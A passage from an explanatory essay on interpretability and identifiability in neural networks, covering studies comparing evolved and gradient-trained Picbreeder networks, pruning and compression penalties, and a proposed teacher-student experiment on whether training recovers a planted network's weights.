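Making the network larger does not seem to help by itself. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect sub-networks. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

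A perfect score on these criteria is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. Interventions are most useful when researchers write down rival explanations and find an intervention for which those explanations predict different results.

#### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks whose outputs match but whose internals differ. Its examples came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image comes from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One evolved network draws a skull.

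Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers, then gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same colours. In effect, the copy was a student the same size as its teacher, the evolved network. The two networks produce skull images that look identical.

The networks take only coordinates as input, so each neuron's activity can also be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorts the picture.

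One objection is that the trained network may contain the same information in a different arrangement. The evolved network has neurons that pass their input on unchanged. If two of them carry u and v, another network could carry u + v and u − v, recover u and v later, and still compute the same function. Kumar and colleagues reply that the trained network's patterns contain fine detail unlike anything in the skull, and that mixing smooth patterns cannot produce such detail. They also found the same contrast when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one views the neurons.

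Another objection is that the comparison covers only a few images, selected by people, who tend to like symmetry. Gradient descent may not be the cause either. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target image, without human guidance, produced more bloated networks than the originals.

Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends partly on which connections exist. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's wiring, randomised its other weights and trained it again. Some but not all of the symmetric structure returned. In this case, starting with much of the right support helped, but training did not recover the original weights.

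Do and colleagues also pruned dense networks by removing neurons whose activity resembled that of others. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining patterns more regular. They scored each network by the share of its non-zero weights that could change slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, so sparsity alone did not produce the structure. One weakness of the score is that it also counts weights that hardly affect the picture.

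Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, showed that gradient descent can reach more regular internals than Kumar and colleagues had found. They trained a second network to compress the activity patterns of the first, and penalised the first for patterns that were hard to compress. In successful runs, the first network drew a Picbreeder butterfly nearly as well as before, and its neurons were more often symmetric. Results varied with the random seed. They also varied with the form of the penalty, as one version produced many redundant neurons and another produced neurons that emphasised the butterfly's outline. Regular internals are therefore not evidence that training has recovered the evolved network's weights.

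### A worked experiment

A planted experiment could combine the tests above and show which premise fails if recovery does not occur.

The teachers could be ten networks, each with ten inputs, eight tanh neurons and one output. Each neuron reads three of the inputs, so each teacher has 40 non-zero parameters. The incoming and outgoing weights have absolute values between 0.5 and 1.5, the biases have absolute values between 0.2 and 1, and half the outgoing weights are negative. Vlačić and Bölcskei's theorem covers these networks if they contain no redundant neurons.

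The inputs are standard Gaussian. Each teacher labels datasets of 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 examples, with noise of standard deviation 0, 0.01 or 0.1. The teacher's outputs would typically vary by about 2, so even the largest noise is modest.

Every student has 32 tanh neurons and 385 parameters, so a copy of the teacher would leave 345 of them at zero. Students train with and without a smooth ℓ0 penalty, using 64-bit numbers, until their losses stop falling. The researchers choose the size of the penalty on five other teachers and then keep it fixed. After training with the penalty, they hold the zeros in place and refit the other weights without the penalty to undo any shrinkage.

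For each dataset and each version of the loss, 20 students start from random weights. One more starts from a copy of the teacher, with every parameter shifted randomly by up to 0.01 so that the spare neurons have a gradient. This makes 5,040 runs, which is practical for networks of this size. If one random start in ten succeeded, at least one of the 20 would succeed about 88% of the time.

The researchers then merge redundant neurons, pair the rest with the teacher's and record:

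- the output error on new inputs, and on inputs three times as large;
- precision and recall, counting a weight as non-zero if its size exceeds 0.1;
- the typical parameter error;
- the distances between students from different starts.

Repeating the comparison with an unrelated teacher shows what scores to expect by chance.

For each dataset, the researchers select the randomly started student with the lowest penalised loss, without looking at the teacher's weights. The result would favour recovery if the selected student had exactly the right support for at least nine of the ten teachers at 32,000 examples and the highest noise level. Its parameter error should also be at most twice that of the student that started at the teacher, and should roughly halve each time the amount of data quadruples. If changing a weight by 1 changes the outputs by about 0.2, the error in that weight should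 fall from about 0.022 at 500 examples to 0.003 at 32,000.

The result would favour approximation if the selected students predicted as well as those that started at the teacher, but had weights hardly closer to their own teacher's than to an unrelated one's, even with the most data. Other comparisons would help to locate the cause:

| Result with the most data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The student that started at the teacher stays there and has a clearly lower penalised loss than every random start | Training cannot find the teacher (premise 4) |
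| A random start has a clearly lower penalised loss and different weights | The objective prefers another network on these data (premise 2) |
| Both have nearly the same loss and outputs, but their weights are far apart | The outputs barely constrain the weights (premise 3) |

The students trained without a sparsity penalty show whether the penalty made a difference. If they matched the teacher as often as the penalized students once redundant neurons were merged, the experiment would support recovery but not the claim that a preference for sparse networks makes recovery possible.
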